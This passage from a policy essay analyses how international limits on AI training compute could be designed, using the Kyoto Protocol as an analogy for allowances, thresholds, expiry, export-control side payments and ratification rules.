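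They could remove that surplus by giving no state more than it currently uses, so B would get 12. But if B knew about the rule in advance, it would have a reason to build up to 30 before the agreement took effect. The 2012 Doha rules for Kyoto's second period avoided this by comparing each state's new target with its average emissions in 2008 to 2010, years that were already over.

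## Would generous compute allowances bring states into a limit, and at what cost?

Russia's surplus let it join the Kyoto Protocol while giving up almost nothing. A generous compute allowance could bring in a state that is behind in AI, but it could not make joining that easy for the leading state. Spare compute would also be more dangerous than surplus emission allowances, because a state could put it into one very large training run. Any fixed allowance would become less restrictive over time, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

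### What a leading state would give up

Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol once the benefits outweighed the cost of complying and the value of waiting. Its surplus allowances had already cut the cost of complying to about zero. A large compute allowance would similarly lower the cost of complying with a compute limit. Companies could keep running finished models for their customers, and a state with more allowances than it used would give up nothing at first.

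The leading state's position is different because its compute use is growing. If its use grew at the recent world rate of 2.6 times a year, an allowance equal to its current use would be 62% less than it wanted a year later. Joining would require no sacrifice only if the allowance grew as fast as demand, and then it would limit nothing. Kyoto could include a member whose limit restricted nothing, because Russia's ratification brought the limits on the EU, Japan and Canada into force. A compute agreement could not make that exception for the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

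The potential losses are also much larger than any Russia faced. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) says that AI companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. It also says that governments privately compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons and fear that a rival could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that its plan would give up the American lead.

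However, an advantage over a rival is relative, so a state gives up less by accepting a limit if its rival accepts one too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two states that each decide whether to pause AI development or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state choosing between the rows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
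| State advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without an agreement, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0. Pausing together would gain each of them 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. But each would gain still more by advancing secretly, so they have to spend part of the 1.5 on monitoring. Both will join and comply only if

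ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27

Here w is the response window, the number of months a state has to react to a rival's secret advance. The left side is the detection rate needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the highest rate the states would pay for if each expected detection a month costs 27. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 expected detections a month, and the states would pay for up to 0.056. Monitoring at the required rate costs each state 0.86 and leaves it a net gain of 0.64.

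Gan chose these values for illustration, and the result depends heavily on how dangerous governments think AI is. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both states race and 10% if both pause. If governments thought racing added no danger, they would gain only 0.6 from pausing together under the same formulas, while the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost about 2.5. A leading state would therefore have to join mainly because it feared AI, and the size of its allowance would matter less.

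Giving one state a generous compute allowance would also make joining less attractive to others. Russia's surplus emission allowances did not make Japan less secure, but a larger compute allowance for either China or the United States would worry the other.

### Spare allowances and single training runs

The damage from climate change depends on total emissions. Russia's leftover allowances did no harm, because nobody emitted the tonnes they would have covered. An unused compute allowance is harmless too, but using even a small part of it could be dangerous if a single powerful model is enough to cause harm.

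Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents. Suppose an agreement left it with a surplus of 5% of that, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Within four months, those chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the largest that any of the four published proposals would allow. If a country emitted 5% more, the damage from its emissions would rise by roughly 5%, but an extra 5% of its compute could be enough to produce the one model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

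Trading and saving allowances would add to this risk. When one state sells another an emission allowance, the total stays the same and so does the damage. But a developer that bought spare compute allowances from ten states could combine them in one run, which would raise the danger without raising the total. Likewise, a state that saved 10^26 FLOP a year for five years could use it all in one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

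Total compute still matters. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using a powerful one, and weights them equally in the baseline case. Developers can also run many small experiments to find better algorithms. Aguirre therefore proposes hard caps on both training and operation.

A per-run threshold beneath the allowance would make a surplus much safer. Suppose a state has 10^27 FLOP to spare. It could use all of it to train one model if there were no threshold, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would limit it to smaller models, such as a hundred at the threshold, none more powerful than the agreement allowed anyone to build. Governments could then set a generous total allowance, so that existing AI businesses kept running, while strictly limiting the size of each run.

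Generous allowances would reduce a state's commercial losses from joining more than its strategic losses. A leading state would still lose the ability to train the largest models, however many allowances it received. The strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would rule out new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), both from 2025.

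Developers might also try to evade a per-run threshold by spreading one run over several hidden sites. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In about a week, they could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty requires approval and monitoring.

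### Why the same allowance does more each year

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years

effective allowance = original allowance × a^t

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put *a*, the yearly multiplier from better algorithms, at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then compared models within the same family, which share a training method but differ in size, to isolate the effect of extra compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models over time to better algorithms. At a rate of 6 a year, 10^25 FLOP would achieve after two years what took 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

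The estimate is very uncertain. The three model families used, all versions of Meta's Llama, showed yearly gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range was 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the highest figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from an earlier study, and Scher and colleagues use 3.

| Yearly gain | What 10^25 FLOP can match after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP can match what 10^27 does now |
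|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 years |

The last column compares the strictest and loosest published thresholds. With a sixfold gain each year, the strictest threshold would permit models within four years that are as capable as those the loosest permits today.

A limit on compute would still slow AI progress. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and a limit would stop that growth. Leading models improved by 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and better algorithms alone would have improved them by about 0.3. With compute frozen, progress would have been a little over half as fast, if algorithms had kept improving at the same rate.

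Generous allowances might not bring states into a limit, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* covers 36 innovations that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible on no more than 8 H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine needed almost no operations, though some of these required many chips for testing. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the threshold in the strictest proposed ban.

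The study counts only the experiments that researchers published, so it misses failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. The compute used to develop innovations was also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level could start to slow progress. Scher and colleagues do not rely on a cap having this effect and would also restrict research into better algorithms.

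Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban at 10^27 FLOP, the level Miotti and Aguirre propose, would have allowed all of them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a cap on total compute might slow progress more than a high per-run threshold.

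### Expiry and revision

Compute allowances should therefore shrink automatically. To keep their effect constant, governments would divide both the allowances and the per-run threshold each year by a, the yearly gain. After two years, a threshold of 10^25 should fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 if the gain is threefold, or 2.8 × 10^23 if it is sixfold. Nobody knows the right figure in advance, so governments would need to test new models regularly and adjust the rate.

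If compute allowances stay fixed unless every state agrees to cut them, any state that benefits can refuse, much as the states with surplus emission allowances resisted limits on carrying them over. That veto would apply only to loosening the limit if allowances shrank by default. Saved allowances should expire quickly, perhaps within a year. If a given amount of compute achieves six times as much each year, an allowance saved for two years would achieve 36 times as much as when the state received it.

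In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that such an agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far.

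Five years is too long for a fixed limit. If the same compute achieves three times as much each year, it will achieve 243 times as much after five years. If it achieves six times as much each year, the increase will be nearly 7,800-fold. Finke recognises that a limit on compute would not stop AI progress, but he concentrates on when to raise the limit, although lowering it is the more urgent problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets governments change the thresholds while the agreement is in force. Sastry, Heim and colleagues likewise recommended periodic reviews of which computing technologies governments control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

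Governments could not keep lowering the threshold forever, because ever smaller groups of chips could exceed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute, or a great deal from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips and watching known data centres would still work at low thresholds, but that searches for hidden chips would fail. An agreement that limited only compute would probably work for a while and then become unenforceable.

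Gan finds another reason for early reviews. States keep installing chips during a pause, so a state that cheats later can catch up faster. In the model, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Once it falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 19 months, deterring cheating costs more than the states gain from the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement reaches that point after 32 months.

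That calculation assumes installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. A per-run threshold would not stop this growth, but a cap on the total would slow it, giving governments longer to respond. This is a good reason to combine the two, even if the most dangerous models come from single runs.

Governments could also limit models' measured ability, which would take better algorithms into account without a new negotiation. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). This loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on this loss and still make its models much more capable. Finke sees promise in limits on ability but notes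 that nobody has defined one that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around it.

### Could access to chips play the part of WTO support?

The EU's support for Russia's WTO entry was valuable to Russia and did not change Kyoto's limits. For China, the nearest equivalent might be easier access to American chips. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says a new rule aims to stop companies from getting around American export limits by renting chips abroad.

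*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule applies worldwide. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a licence.

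The United States could offer to grant these licences freely if China joined a compute agreement. It could deliver this on its own, unlike the EU with Russia's entry to the WTO. It has already bargained with one export rule, which it suspended until November 2026 in exchange for China suspending controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. But every control that the United States relaxes for other reasons leaves it with less to offer. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

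Chips are what the agreement would limit, so giving China chips to join would be like giving Russia coal-fired power stations to join Kyoto. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months, so a transfer that large would make it unworkable from the start. This is an extreme case, because the United States has at least five times as much compute as China and would be very unlikely to offer to close the whole gap. A smaller transfer would shorten the response window by less.

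Remote access would be safer than selling chips. A state that bought chips would keep them if it later left the agreement, but the operator of a data centre abroad could cut off a customer and check the size of its training runs. The checks would matter because even the compute allowed without a licence under the new rule could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five months. These controls also make remote access less attractive to China, which would be relying on a rival's permission.

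Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This makes more sense for states with few chips of their own and no prospect of leading in AI, since a modest amount of monitored compute could benefit them a lot without bringing them near the frontier.

A side payment unrelated to AI would avoid the problem. It might also have to go to the United States, which would give up the larger lead. For example, China could offer secure supplies of rare earths or trade concessions.

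### Who should be able to block the agreement?

Kyoto's entry-into-force rule was based on countries' shares of past emissions. A similar rule for compute would probably give the United States, but not China, a veto. The table uses Epoch AI's shares of chips by destination, which are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

| Share of world compute needed for entry into force | Can the United States block it alone? | Can China block it alone? |
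|---|---|---|
| 25% | no | no |
| 55% (as under Kyoto) | yes | no |
| 85% | yes | no |
| 95% | yes | yes |

China could block the agreement only if the threshold were above 90%. At that level, smaller states that together hold about 10% of the world's compute could block it too. If governments want both powers to be indispensable, the treaty should name them instead of relying on shares of compute.

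The alternative is a rule that neither power can block, such as a count of ratifications. Such a rule could have worked for Kyoto because each ton of emissions adds to climate damage, so a treaty that covers half of all emissions can do roughly half as much good as one that covers them all. A compute limit that left out either power might do almost no good. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

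Requiring both states to join before the limit takes effect also protects each from being bound alone. In Gan's model, a state that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.6, worse than the 1.0 it gets from an open race. Few governments would accept a limit that could bind them before it bound their main rival.

The drawback is that either state could hold out for a side payment, as Russia did. Russia lost little by waiting. Delay could seem dangerous to both AI powers if they believed a catastrophe was possible, but a state that was catching up might think its bargaining position would improve. The two could avoid a contest over who ratified last by agreeing to ratify on the same day. What either could demand is also limited by the other's gain. With Gan's illustrative figures, each state's net gain is 0.64, so a state asked to give up more than that would prefer to race.

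Governments could split the agreement so that a holdout couldn't delay all of it. Chip registers, reporting and inspections could begin once a set number of states had ratified, while the limits would take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, in which states start with transparency measures and build up to the full limits. Starting early would also give inspectors time to find existing chips before anyone had to rely on their figures.

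Russia lost its leverage once it ratified Kyoto, but the United States and China would keep theirs after ratifying a compute agreement. Kyoto survived Canada's withdrawal, whereas a compute agreement would probably collapse if either power left, and Finke's proposal would let them leave at four months' notice. A side payment would therefore work better in instalments, such as licences for remote access that governments renewed each year, than as a single concession at the start.

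Other states would have leverage even if the treaty's entry rule gave them no veto. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories and ASML's sales records to track new chips, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for something in return.
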